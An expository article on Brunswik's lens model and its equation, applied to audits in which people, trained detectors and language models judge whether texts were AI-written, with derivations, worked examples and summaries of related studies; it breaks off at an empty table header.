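# Brunswik's lens model and the cues that people and machines use when they judge AI outputs

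## What the lens model is and who the judges are

The lens model is a framework from psychology for studying judgments about things that the judge cannot observe directly. For example, a physician infers from a biopsy slide how long a patient will live, and a loan officer infers from a company's accounts whether it will go bankrupt. Egon Brunswik (1903–1955), a psychologist who worked in Vienna and later at Berkeley, devised the model to study perception, and other researchers applied it to medicine, education and weather forecasting. More recently, researchers have used it in audits of artificial intelligence, in which people and computer programs judge the same AI-generated texts, images or systems. The model helps researchers determine whether two judges who are about equally accurate rely on the same features of the items, which accuracy figures alone do not show.

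### One set of messages, two judges

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports an audit of this kind. Students in a psychology course had written short chat posts in German, and two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote counterparts on the same topics. Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words and discarded shorter ones, which left 300 messages, 61 by students and 239 by the models. Human readers in a separate experiment told them apart with an AUC of .82, which means that, given a random AI message and a random human message, they would rate the AI message as more AI-like 82% of the time. Guessing would give .50. A simple classifier that Laubrock fitted to word frequencies did somewhat better, with the equivalent of an AUC of about .89.

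Even with scores this close, readers and the classifier could disagree about many messages. If a reader and a detector each classify 75 out of 100 messages correctly, they may give the same verdict on all 100, or opposite verdicts on as many as 50. Laubrock does not compare readers and classifier message by message, but the corpus suggests how they could differ. The students used more adjectives, proper nouns and long words, while the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs, longer sentences and a more varied vocabulary. A reader who takes long words for a sign of machine writing would mistake a student who uses many of them for an AI. A detector fitted to the corpus would count long words as a sign of student writing and classify that student correctly, but it might flag another student who writes long sentences with many verbs. The reader and the detector could then have similar scores while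 making mostly different mistakes.

There is some evidence of this pattern. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people who judged whether product reviews were real or generated were right 50.8% of the time, and language models did as badly or worse. But people and models differed in precision (the share of the reviews they called fake that were fake) and recall (the share of the fakes they caught), so they did not make the same mistakes. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found no significant correlation between the accuracy of its human participants and that of AI detection systems, though a study of about forty people could easily miss a modest correlation.

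### The terms

In the lens model, the *criterion* is the property the judge tries to infer, which here is whether an AI wrote the message. A *cue* is an observable feature of the item, such as its average word length. *Cue validity* is how strongly a cue correlates with the criterion in a given set of items, and *cue utilisation* is how strongly it correlates with the judge's verdicts. The judge's *achievement*, written r_a, is the correlation between the verdicts and the criterion. The usual diagram shows the criterion on the left, the cues in a column in the middle, and the verdict on the right. Lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and converge on the verdict, like rays through a lens.

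Cue validities belong to the messages, so two judges of the same messages share them, but each judge has its own set of utilisations. A judge's utilisation of a cue can have the opposite sign to the cue's validity. In Laubrock's corpus, the students used more long words, but Gemma 3 12B, a language model from Google, leaned towards "AI" when a message had longer words (a correlation of .24).

People misweight cues too. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* (2016), Yang and Thompson gave 34 experienced nurses and 63 student nurses the vital signs of 25 patients and asked which patients were at risk of acute deterioration. They calculated the relative weight a nurse gave each cue by dividing the size of its correlation with the nurse's judgments by the sum for all five cues. They calculated each cue's relative validity the same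 way, using what had actually happened to the patients. On paper cases, the typical nurse gave too much weight to temperature (.149, compared with a relative validity of .052) and too little to level of consciousness (.245, compared with .301).

The same two-sided analysis works for conversation. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people were less likely to call a teammate an AI if the teammate took longer to reply. The researchers then used the same cues to model the teammates' true identities, including only groups of two humans and one AI so that the make-up of the group could not reveal who was an AI.

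### From perception to a pair of regressions

Brunswik started from the premise that cues are only probabilistically related to the world. Even if the physical world is perfectly lawful, an organism perceives it only through fallible cues. For example, a large image on the retina usually means that an object is near, but sometimes means that the object is big. Brunswik therefore argued that psychology should study the environment as carefully as the organism, because we can't tell whether a perceiver uses a cue well without knowing how reliable the cue is.

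Kenneth Hammond, who had studied with Brunswik, saw that a clinician is in much the same position. The clinician can't see a patient's illness directly and has to infer it from test scores and symptoms, none of which is conclusive alone. According to *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of lens model studies (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a group of 1964 papers by Hammond and colleagues and by the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker was important in advancing the model. These papers put it into statistical form, in which the researcher fits two linear regressions on the same cues, one to predict the criterion and the other to predict the judge's verdicts.

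Besides achievement, the analysis gives four numbers. *Environmental predictability* (R_e) is how well the cues together predict the criterion, and *judge consistency* (R_s) is how well they predict the verdicts. The *matching index* (G) is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the judge combines the cues in much the same way as the regression that predicts the criterion. *Unmodelled agreement* (C) is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It rises above zero when, for instance, the judge makes good use of a cue that the researcher never measured. Tucker's lens model equation expresses achievement (r_a) in terms of these four numbers.

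### Interchangeable cues and representative items

Cues in natural settings overlap. Prose with long words also tends to have many nouns and to be hard to read, so a judge who cannot use one of these features can use another and judge almost as well. Brunswik called this interchangeability *vicarious functioning*. It makes judges harder to compare, because a reader who goes by readability and a detector that goes by word length may reach nearly the same verdicts with quite different cue weights. It is also a problem for the regression method, which fits a single set of weights to each judge. Karelaia and Hogarth concede that this does not capture judges who rely on different cues for different items.

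Overlap between cues may also matter for learning. Karelaia and Hogarth multiply G by R_s to get the judge's own contribution to achievement. When cues overlapped heavily, this product averaged .46 in tasks that gave no opportunity to learn and .83 in tasks that did. The opportunity to learn made no difference when cues were independent. The studies being compared also differ in other ways, so these results are suggestive at best.

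Brunswik also held that researchers should sample items as carefully as they sample people. In this approach, called *representative design*, the items come from the environment in which the judge normally works, and their cues vary and overlap as much as they do there. Yang and Thompson followed it when they drew their 25 patients at random from 673 real cases. Laboratory researchers often have not. The cues did not overlap at all in 62% of the laboratory tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, but they overlapped at least somewhat in every field task.

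The choice of items can reverse the result of an audit of AI output. Laubrock fitted probes (simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations) to newspaper articles and applied them unchanged to the chat messages. With the Gemma models, the probes ranked the messages the wrong way round, with an AUC of about .37. A cue that indicates machine writing in a news story can indicate a student's writing in a group chat, so any claim about a cue's validity should be stated with the genre, the generator and the generator's instructions.

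Brunswik called cue validity *ecological validity*. Most psychologists now use that phrase for the realism of a study, a change that Hammond criticized at length in 1998. An audit that uses real messages and ordinary readers can be ecologically valid in the modern sense even if every cue in it has an ecological validity near zero in Brunswik's sense.

### Where the judges get their cue weights

People form their ideas of what AI output looks like from the output they have seen and from what others say about it, mostly without learning whether their guesses were right. Many of them judge it poorly. In one study included in a systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 60 trainee teachers sorted school essays with 49.9% accuracy. In another, 17 medical school admissions readers reached 56% on personal statements. Laubrock's readers did unusually well by comparison. Experience seems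 to help. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave annotators sets of 60 articles, half of them generated to match the titles of the other half. Non-experts performed at about chance, while five people who often wrote with ChatGPT were highly accurate. Exposure is the obvious explanation, though frequent users may differ from other people in other ways too.

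A *trained detector* is a classifier fitted to labelled examples to give one kind of verdict. It learns whatever separated the labels in those examples, so it is very good on similar material and unpredictable elsewhere. Laubrock's word classifier was trained on part of the chat corpus and tested on the rest. EditLens's developers trained it on English text to estimate how much an AI had edited a passage, and the training data contained nothing like these messages. Its AUC was .99 on Laubrock's German textbook summaries, .73 on newspaper segments, and .57 on the chats, which is barely better than guessing.

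A *language model judge* is a general language model prompted to grade, compare or classify items. Its cue weights come from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and from post-training, in which developers turn it into an assistant. Neither stage may include practice at the kind of judgment the prompt asks for. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of two openly documented models, covering all 939,344 conversations for one and a sample of 373,520 for the other. The search found thousands of statements to judge as true or false but no judgments of authorship, though it relied on word patterns and could have missed some. Laubrock suspects that such models have absorbed an outdated stereotype of AI prose as formal and impersonal, but could not test this directly.

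Language models will also explain their verdicts if asked. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched such explanations for eight categories of cue, including hedging and personal voice, which human readers also mention. An explanation shows which cues a judge reports, but those cues may not have affected the verdict, whether the judge is a model or a person.

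### How well people do

Meta-analyses of decades of lens model research give a baseline for human judges. An earlier version of Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) covered 259 tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments; the published version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013), Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann corrected the results of 31 studies for measurement error and other flaws in study design.

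| Average | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and colleagues, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement (r_a) | .55 | .39 | .45 |
| Matching index (G) | .81 | .63 | .77 |
| Environmental predictability (R_e) | .79 | .73 | .81 |
| Judge consistency (R_s) | .80 | .77 | .85 |
| Unmodelled agreement (C) | .05 | left out | left out |

Differences in feedback explain the gap between .55 and .39. Most of Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks let people learn over many trials, while Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies with feedback, reasoning that managers and physicians seldom get any. Karelaia and Hogarth's average for tasks that offered no chance to learn is .44. The lower figures are more relevant to audits of AI output.

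Results also vary widely around the averages. When three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, their ratings did not correlate with how long the patients lived. Forecasts of the next day's maximum temperature correlated at .96 with the outcome. Expertise made little difference overall. In the data of Kaufmann and colleagues, students did slightly better than experts before correction and about equally well after it.

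Correction raises every figure because noise in a measurement pulls correlations towards zero. If a physician would rate the same slide differently next week, the observed r_a understates how well the physician's settled opinion tracks the disease. Kaufmann and colleagues estimated the noise from studies in which judges repeated their judgments, and assumed a reliability of .90 in fields that had no such studies. The corrected averages do not together describe one typical judge, because they come from partly different sets of tasks, with different corrections. Multiplying G, R_e and R_s should give most of r_a, but their corrected averages multiply to about .53, well above the r_a of .45. Adjusting for unpublished studies also lowered R_s from .85 to .66.

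Kaufmann and colleagues left out C because earlier work had put it at only .08 on average. Leaving it out may not be justified for the audits discussed here. Many experimental papers never reported C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as zero. C averaged .03 when the experimenter gave people the cue values, .13 when people had to find the cues themselves, and .17 among experts. Someone reading a chat message also has to find the cues, and may well notice some that no researcher has listed.

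## The equation for two judges who see the same items

The lens model equation splits a judge's achievement into a part that the measured cues account for and a part that they do not:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

The equation's present form comes from a peer review. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch submitted a paper containing an earlier version to *Psychological Review*, and the editor sent the paper to Tucker. An obituary of Tucker in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2004* (2004) quotes Hammond's account of what followed. Tucker found nothing wrong with the paper, but he worked out a simpler version of the equation to help its authors. Hammond urged the editor to publish the review. This astonished Tucker, who rewrote the review to introduce the matching index, G. Both papers appeared in 1964.

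The same algebra works if a second judge's verdicts replace the criterion. Researchers can then analyse the agreement between a person and a machine the same way they analyse the accuracy of either.

### Deriving the equation

*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study by Hammond that shows what goes into the two regressions. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The criterion was the patient's score on a standard IQ test. For each psychologist, both regressions use the same four cues and the same 78 patients. The median psychologist's achievement was .47.

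Let Y_e be the criterion and Y_s the judge's verdicts, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A least-squares regression finds the weighted sum of the cues that makes the squared errors as small as possible in total. It therefore splits each variable into a prediction, marked with a hat, and a residual:

Y_e = Ŷ_e + ε_e

Y_s = Ŷ_s + ε_s

The correlation between two variables on this scale is the average of their products. Multiplying out the two sums gives four terms:

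r_a = mean(Ŷ_e Ŷ_s) + mean(Ŷ_e ε_s) + mean(ε_e Ŷ_s) + mean(ε_e ε_s)

The two middle terms are zero because neither residual correlates with either prediction. A least-squares residual never correlates with a cue in its own regression. If it did, a small change in that cue's weight would reduce the squared error, which the fitted weights already minimize. The residual therefore cannot correlate with a weighted sum of those cues either, and both predictions are weighted sums of the same cues.

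The first term is G, the correlation between the two predictions, multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of Ŷ_e is R_e. This is because R_e is defined as the correlation between Y_e and Ŷ_e, which equals mean(Y_e Ŷ_e) divided by the standard deviation of Ŷ_e. The residual contributes nothing to mean(Y_e Ŷ_e), so that mean is the variance of Ŷ_e, and dividing it by the standard deviation gives the standard deviation. The same reasoning applies to R_s, so the first term is G R_e R_s.

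The criterion has a variance of 1, and the prediction accounts for R_e² of it, so the residual has a variance of 1 − R_e². The last term is the correlation between the residuals, C, multiplied by their standard deviations, √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²).

The equation is an identity, so it holds exactly for any set of items, cues and verdicts, whatever produced them. The derivation does not assume that the judge adds up cues, that the cues cause anything, or that they have a straight-line relation to the criterion. The equation also holds when the criterion has only two values, such as 1 for AI and 0 for human. Standardising the variables is convenient but not necessary, and Castellan (1973), in *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, set out the linear lens model without it. Because the equation always balances, the balance is not evidence that it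 describes the judge well.

The equation requires both residuals to be uncorrelated with all the cues. This condition can fail if the two regressions use different items, for example when people rate 200 messages but the researchers estimate the cue validities from 300. It also fails with methods of fitting the weights other than ordinary least squares. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, a study that used logistic regression, had to add two terms to the equation, each for the correlation between one regression's predictions and the other's residuals. Laubrock computes the components by ordinary least squares and also gives cross-validated values of R_e, R_s and G, based on predictions for messages left out of the fitting. These values are better estimates of how well the cues would predict new messages, but they need not add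 up to r_a.

### Replacing the criterion with a second judge

Nothing in the derivation requires Y_e to be the truth. If H is a human judge and M a machine that judges the same items, their agreement is

r_HM = G_HM R_H R_M + C_HM √(1 − R_H²) √(1 − R_M²)

Here R_H and R_M replace R_e and R_s. G_HM is the correlation between the two judges' predicted verdicts, and C_HM is the correlation between their residuals. This form of the equation has no criterion, so researchers can use it even when nobody knows the right answers.

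Hammond laid the groundwork for this approach in 1965 with a theory of conflict between people who want the same thing but judge the situation differently. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) reviews the research that followed, which declined sharply after the mid-1970s. G measures how similar two people's policies are, meaning their ways of turning cues into verdicts, and each R measures how consistently a person follows their own policy. Two people can share a policy and still disagree on many cases because they apply it inconsistently. Researchers in this tradition call this false disagreement. If G is 1, both values of R are .7 and C is zero, the verdicts correlate at only .49.

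In the standard experiment, researchers first trained two people to rely on different cues and then asked them to agree on joint judgments. Berndt Brehmer, who ran many of these experiments, found that the pairs' policies became more alike while their disagreement hardly shrank. People gave up their old policies faster than they took up new ones, so they became less consistent. In the equation, G, the similarity of their policies, might rise from .5 to .9 while R, each person's consistency, falls from .90 to .67. Agreement would stay at about .40, so measuring it alone would miss the change in their policies.

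Low G and low values of R also call for different remedies. Hammond and Brehmer built a computer program, POLICY, that let people see their own policies, compare them and find out how a change would affect the conflict. Dhami and Olsson report that this kind of feedback can reduce conflict faster. It is an obvious thing to try when G is low. When G is high but the values of R are low, the two judges already have similar policies, and they would gain more from applying their shared policy mechanically.

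R needs more careful interpretation when one of the judges is a machine. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* credits lens model research with separating the errors that imperfect cues make unavoidable from those that come from using the cues inconsistently, and adds that inconsistency usually limits human judgment more than bias does. Inconsistency lowers R_s, the lens model's "judge consistency", but so does relying on features that the researchers did not measure or combining features in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce. For either of these reasons, a trained detector that gives the same message exactly the same score every time could still have an R_M of .5. Researchers have to show the judge the same items twice to find out how much of a low R comes from inconsistency.

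### Similar verdicts from different weights

Researchers can also compare two judges' weights one cue at a time. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens model this way to examine whether organisations and language models weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree. Comparing weights and comparing by G can give different answers when the cues are correlated. If H uses only readability and M uses only word length, and the two cues correlate at .9, then G_HM is .9 even though the judges share no cue.

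Brehmer found the same effect in pairs of people. They agreed more when the cues were correlated than when the cues were independent, even though they had done less to make their policies similar. So if an audit finds high agreement between people and a detector on ordinary prose, where many features occur together, that gives little reason to expect agreement on texts where they don't. One example is a text that someone has edited to shorten its words but not its sentences.

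The two judges may use different cues, and may not even have access to the same ones. A person may see a source label that the researchers withhold from the machine, while a detector may use word probabilities that no reader could calculate. Regressing each judge's verdicts on only that judge's own cues may leave the two middle terms of the derivation nonzero.

For example, suppose there are two uncorrelated cues, A and B. H gives A a weight of .6 and B a weight of .5, while M uses only B, with a weight of .8. Their true agreement is .5 × .8 = .40. But suppose the researchers believe, perhaps from what H told them, that H uses only A, so they regress H's verdicts on A and M's on B. Neither the two sets of predictions nor the two sets of residuals are correlated, so the equation gives an agreement of zero. The missing .40 comes from the correlation between the predictions for M and the residuals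 for H, which contain H's use of B.

The simplest solution is to regress each judge's verdicts on the union of the two cue sets. In this case R_H is .78, R_M is .80 and G_HM is .64, and their product is .40, as it should be. *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (Stewart, 1976) extended the equation to judges who do not rely on the same cues.

A drawback of using the union is that each added cue requires estimating another weight from the same items. Some of the weights can also look odd. For example, a reader who cannot calculate word probabilities may still receive a weight for them if they correlate with something the reader noticed but the researchers did not measure. Such a weight describes a pattern in the verdicts and does not show that the reader used the cue.

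### A worked example

Suppose H and M both rate the same large set of messages on how likely it is that an AI wrote each one. The researchers measure three cues, which are uncorrelated with one another. All the numbers are invented.

| Cue | Validity | H's weight | M's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sentence length | .5 | .64 | 0 |
| 2. Share of verbs | .4 | 0 | .8 |
| 3. Formal tone | 0 | .5 | 0 |

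H relies on sentence length, which is informative, and on formal tone, which is not. M relies only on verbs. The parts of H's verdicts, M's verdicts and the criterion that the cues leave unexplained are unrelated to one another. Laubrock found a real case similar to H's reliance on formal tone. When language models judged whether reviews were truthful, all of them, after post-training, took long and detailed reviews to be truthful, although this cue had a validity of only .03.

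Because the cues are uncorrelated, each weight is also the correlation between the cue and the verdicts, and achievement is the sum of each weight times the matching validity. H achieves .64 × .5 = .32, and M achieves .8 × .4 = .32. For the same reason, each R is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so R_e = .64, R_H = .81 and R_M = .80. G is about .62 for both judges, so they match in every component of the equation to within about .01.

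Yet their verdicts do not correlate. No cue has a weight above zero for both judges, so G_HM is zero, and C_HM is also zero. Someone who looked only at the decomposition of each judge's accuracy would think H and M were nearly identical.

If two judges both have an achievement of r, their agreement can fall anywhere from 2r² − 1 to 1. For an achievement of .32, the range is −.80 to 1. The range narrows as achievement rises, and two judges who both achieve .9 must agree at .62 or higher. At the modest achievement common in this field, equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two judges use the same cues.

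Because H and M disagree, they are more useful together than apart. If two judges have the same achievement, r_a, the average of their standardised verdicts has an achievement of r_a √(2 / (1 + r_HM)). H and M have an agreement of zero, so their average has an achievement of .45, compared with .32 for either judge alone. With an agreement of .5 it would be .37, and with perfect agreement averaging would gain nothing. Disagreement does not guarantee a gain. A judge who guesses at random also has an agreement of zero with H, but averaging H's verdicts with random ones would lower achievement from .32 to .23.

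Averaging cancels some of the noise in each judge's verdicts, as it would if H were averaged with a second person of the same habits. It also combines cues 1 and 2, which averaging any number of people like H would not do. Replacing each judge with the regression that predicts its verdicts can separate these two benefits. The validity of that regression is G R_e, which Karelaia and Hogarth calculated for the tasks in their meta-analysis. In the earlier version of their paper, it averaged .64, while the judges themselves averaged .55, because the regression applies a judge's weights consistently. In the example, the regressions for H and M have validities of .39 and .40, and the average of their predictions has a validity of .56. H's reliance on formal tone accounts for most of the gap between .56 and the maximum of .64.

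If the researchers had never thought of counting verbs, they would have fit the same regressions to the same verdicts on the same messages, but without cue 2.

| | H, all cues | M, all cues | H, without cue 2 | M, without cue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental predictability (R_e) | .64 | .64 | .50 | .50 |
| Judge consistency (R_H or R_M) | .81 | .80 | .81 | 0 |
| Matching index (G) | .62 | .62 | .79 | undefined |
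| Unmodelled agreement (C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | .37 |
| Achievement (r_a) | .32 | .32 | .32 | .32 |

M's achievement now comes entirely from the C term. The remaining cues don't predict M's verdicts at all, so R_M is zero and G has no meaning. With real data, R_M would be slightly above zero by chance and G could take almost any value, which is a reason to distrust G whenever either R is small. The regression for M had an achievement of .40 with all three cues and now has an achievement of zero, although M itself is as accurate as before.

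H's matching index changes too, rising from .62 to .79, because the analysis no longer includes a valid cue that H neglects. H now looks like a better-calibrated judge, and M looks like an erratic one that is right for unexplained reasons. A different choice of cues could have reversed these descriptions. If the researchers had omitted sentence length instead, H's achievement would have moved into C, and M would have had a G of 1.

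### What unmodelled agreement can mean

The example shows that a large C may mean only that the researchers left out a cue. A negative C can arise in the same way. If M had taken a high share of verbs as a sign of human writing, the reduced analysis would have given a C of −.37. Researchers can test whether a cue is missing by adding candidate cues to the analysis. Adding a cue does not change r_a, so any change in the second term of the equation is matched by an opposite change in the first, and the size of that change shows how much of the achievement in the second term the new cue accounts for.

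C can also be large when the analysis includes every relevant cue. Suppose that formal tone indicates an AI when the topic is casual and a human when the topic is serious, and that all four combinations of tone and topic are equally common. Neither cue alone correlates with authorship. A judge who follows this rule is always right, but the rule is not a weighted sum of the cues, so neither regression has any predictive power. R_e and R_s are therefore zero, and C is 1. If the researchers add the product of tone and topic as a third cue, the first term accounts for all of the judge's achievement. It makes little sense to ask how much weight such a judge gives to tone. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues note that the importance of a single cue may be impossible to assess when a judge does not simply add cues up.

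Karelaia and Hogarth mention both possibilities, omitted cues and non-linear use of cues. They see a sign of these in the correlation of .28 between C and achievement (r_a) across tasks. This is limited evidence, because C is one of the components of r_a and we would expect some positive correlation from the arithmetic alone. Their finding that C was higher when people had to find the cues for themselves is better evidence that judges use cues that researchers miss.

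A small C is also ambiguous. Dhami and Olsson point out that in the two-judge form it may mean that the judges have different policies that the analysis has not captured, or that one of them has hardly any unexplained variation. The values of R help distinguish these cases. If R_H and R_M are both .95, there is little left to explain. If they are both .4, the analysis leaves most of the variation in the judgments unexplained, and a C near zero means that the judges' unexplained habits have little in common, or that similarities and differences cancel out.

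The effect of C also depends on R_e and R_s. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages for these are about .8 each, which makes the second term C × .37, so their average C of .05 adds only about .02 to achievement. If R_e and R_s were only .3 each, the first term could not exceed .09 even with perfect matching, while a C of .17 would add .15. Ignoring C is reasonable when the experimenter has supplied a handful of cues, but risky when the cues are a short list of features measured in free text.

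C also rises when the labels used as the criterion contain errors and the judge tends to make the same errors. This increase has nothing to do with cues of the criterion, but it raises apparent achievement too. It is a particular danger when a model judges its own output.

### Models of the process of judging

The regressions show which verdicts go with which cues, but not how the judge gets from the cues to a verdict. Gigerenzer and Kurz (2001), in *Vicarious functioning reconsidered*, proposed a "fast and frugal" lens model, in which the judge follows a simple rule and ignores most of the cues. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, summarise the case against regression, which is that people have little reason to weigh and add all the cues if a simpler rule predicts about as well. Regression also leaves out the order in which people look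 for cues and when they stop.

The best-known of these rules, take-the-best, applies to choices between two options. Someone who has to say which of two messages an AI wrote would start with the cue they consider most valid. If only one message has that cue, they decide on that basis and stop. Otherwise, they go on to the next most valid cue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, found in a computer simulation that this rule matched or beat multiple regression.

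Researchers often cannot tell from verdicts alone whether a judge follows such a rule. Suppose a judge adds up three cues, each present or absent, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The first weight is larger than the other two combined, so the first cue determines the choice whenever it separates two messages. Otherwise the second cue does, and then the third. This judge makes exactly the same choices as one who uses take-the-best and never looks beyond the first cue that separates the messages. To tell them apart, researchers need to record which cues people look up or how long they take.

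Experiments that do distinguish the strategies suggest that people use take-the-best only under particular conditions. Scholten and colleagues cite work by Arndt Bröder in which most participants used it only if they had to pay to look up cues, saw the cues one after another, and received feedback. In the other conditions tested, most participants weighed and added the cues. Take-the-best also requires people to know which cues are most valid. An experienced physician may know this, but most readers of AI-generated text have had little chance to learn it.

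Scholten and colleagues set out to model how people learn the validities. Their *diffusion lens model* builds on a standard account of quick decisions between two options, in which evidence accumulates noisily over time until it reaches one of two thresholds. The average speed of accumulation, called the drift rate, depends on how valid the available cues are and how sensitive the person is to that validity. Someone who knows nothing about the cues has a sensitivity of zero and can only guess. Each additional cue also takes time to register before the decision begins.

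They fitted the model to data from two earlier experiments with 98 and 160 participants. On each of 246 trials, a participant saw one to three of four faces, predicted one of two outcomes, such as whether a witness was telling the truth, and then learned whether the prediction was correct. Each face went with the positive outcome at a fixed rate of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. In some conditions the trustworthy-looking faces went with the positive outcome, and in others with the negative one. The fitted sensitivity rose over the session in every condition and was generally higher when the trustworthy-looking faces went with the positive outcome. Each additional face added about 150 milliseconds. Participants also decided on less evidence as they gained experience.

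The model reproduces both choices and response times well, but it does not explain the learning. It has no rule for how feedback changes sensitivity. Instead, it lets sensitivity vary at random from one trial to the next, and the data determine the path. The model also has only one sensitivity per trial, to the combined validity of the faces, so it cannot show that a person relies on one face and neglects another. The regressions are more informative for an audit of which cues two judges use.

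The diffusion model does show that fixed weights can misrepresent a judge who is still learning. A third judge in the worked example might use only sentence length for the first half of the messages and only verbs for the second half. A single regression for the whole session would give each cue a weight of .5, with an R of .71 and a G of .99, which would suggest an erratic judge who combines the two cues almost ideally. But this judge was perfectly consistent within each half and never combined the cues, and fitting the two halves separately would reveal the change. A detector with fixed parameters cannot change in this way during the session, so if an audit gives people feedback as they go, learning alone may lower R_H and leave R_M unchanged.

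## How cue weights are estimated for people and for machines

Whether a comparison between a person and a machine is fair depends on which criterion researchers use, how they measure the cues, how they fit and average the verdicts, and which items they choose. Each choice can change one judge's G or R without changing the other's.

### What takes the criterion's place

The criterion in an audit may be a known fact, such as who wrote a message, or other people's verdicts. Some audits have no criterion, so researchers can only analyse agreement.

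Even when the criterion is a known fact, judges are not on an equal footing, because a trained detector has already been fitted to that fact. If developers fit a detector to authorship labels by least squares, using hundreds of features that include the measured cues, its errors on the training items do not correlate with any of those cues. The labels and the detector's scores differ only by these errors, so regressing either of them on the cues gives the same weights. G is therefore exactly 1, even if the detector barely beats chance. The same holds for an ordinary logistic regression if its predicted probabilities are treated as its judgments.

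A detector's G of 1 on such items therefore reflects how its developers built it, and comparing it with a G of .8 for a reader who never saw a label would be misleading. A fairer test uses texts from a source the developers did not use, where the detector's G can fall too.

If developers train the detector on people's verdicts instead, then by the same argument it learns those people's weights, and its G with the truth is the same as theirs. A detector fitted to the verdicts of H, the human judge in the worked example, would count formal tone as a sign of AI, although the validity of that cue is zero. If its only features were the three measured cues, it would be the same as the regression for H, which was more accurate than H. A detector can therefore be more accurate than the people whose verdicts it was trained on and still repeat their mistakes.

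Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, compared judges with regressions fitted to their verdicts across lens model studies. Replacing the judges with the regressions improved accuracy more when the criterion was objective than when it was a subjective rating or a test score. One possible reason is that a judge and the people who supply a subjective criterion share impressions that no researcher measured. These impressions add to the judge's achievement through C, but the regression leaves them out.

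People's own answers can also serve as the criterion. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) studied synthetic survey respondents, which are language models that answer a questionnaire as a described person. For each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, they gave 31 attributes, including country, age and 21 personal values, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models then answered 15 attitude questions that the participant had also answered. The attributes are the cues. Their relation to the participants' answers gives the validities, and their relation to the models' answers gives the utilisations.

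On average, the attributes predicted 19% of the variance in people's answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. That makes R_e about .44 and R_s about .83 and .85. The models' answers correlated at only .28 and .26 with those of the person described. Suchecki and Florès do not report G, but it follows from their other figures. A judge's verdicts correlate with the predicted criterion at G R_s, which they report as .59 for Gemini and .55 for GPT-5-mini. Dividing by R_s gives a G of roughly .70 and .64. The models' weights are thus moderately good. Much of the shortfall in accuracy arises because people's answers depend on far more than 31 attributes, so even a judge who weighted the attributes perfectly would have reached a correlation of only .44.

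The models relied most on attributes close in meaning to the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, the value a person placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of what the attributes explained in GPT-5-mini's answers. In real people's answers, it accounted for 14%, while country accounted for 36%.

*Whose Alignment?* uses an organisation's past decisions in place of the criterion. Ten language models judged 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and five of them judged 1,000 applicants for credit in Germany. The researchers fitted one logistic regression to the organisation's decisions and another to each model's, then compared the two lists of weights by their cosine, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. In the linear lens model, the cosine equals G if the cues are standardised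 and uncorrelated; otherwise the two can differ. For the court, cosines ranged from −.21 to .84, and models with higher cosines reached the court's verdict more often. For credit, they ranged from −.25 to .06. In a balanced subset of the credit cases, the models agreed with the organisation's decisions 44% to 54% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the regression fitted to those decisions.

A low cosine with the credit decisions is not necessarily a fault, because the regression on those decisions gave personal status and sex as much weight as housing (.16 each) and gave foreign-worker status .13. When the researchers told the models how the organisation had weighted the cues, the average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from .18 to .35, but the weight on foreign-worker status fell for four of the five models. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from .15 to .03, although the model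 labelled the attribute highly important in 57% of cases.

Cosines and correlations also don't measure how often a judge gives a positive rating, so an audit has to report that rate separately. In the balanced subset, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good risks, though their accuracies were similar, at 52.5% and 48.3%.

### Computed cues and rated cues

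Researchers can compute a cue from the item, as when software counts the letters in each word, or ask people to rate the cue, as when readers score how formal a text sounds. Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer (2015), in *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication*, used both methods on the same speech samples. German-speaking and French-speaking actors expressed various emotions while speaking nonsense sentences, and listeners judged the emotion. Software measured eight acoustic features, such as intensity and pitch range, and other listeners rated eight qualities of the voice, such as loudness and roughness.

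| Emotion and actors | Cues | R_e | R_s | G | Share of r_a that the cues account for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
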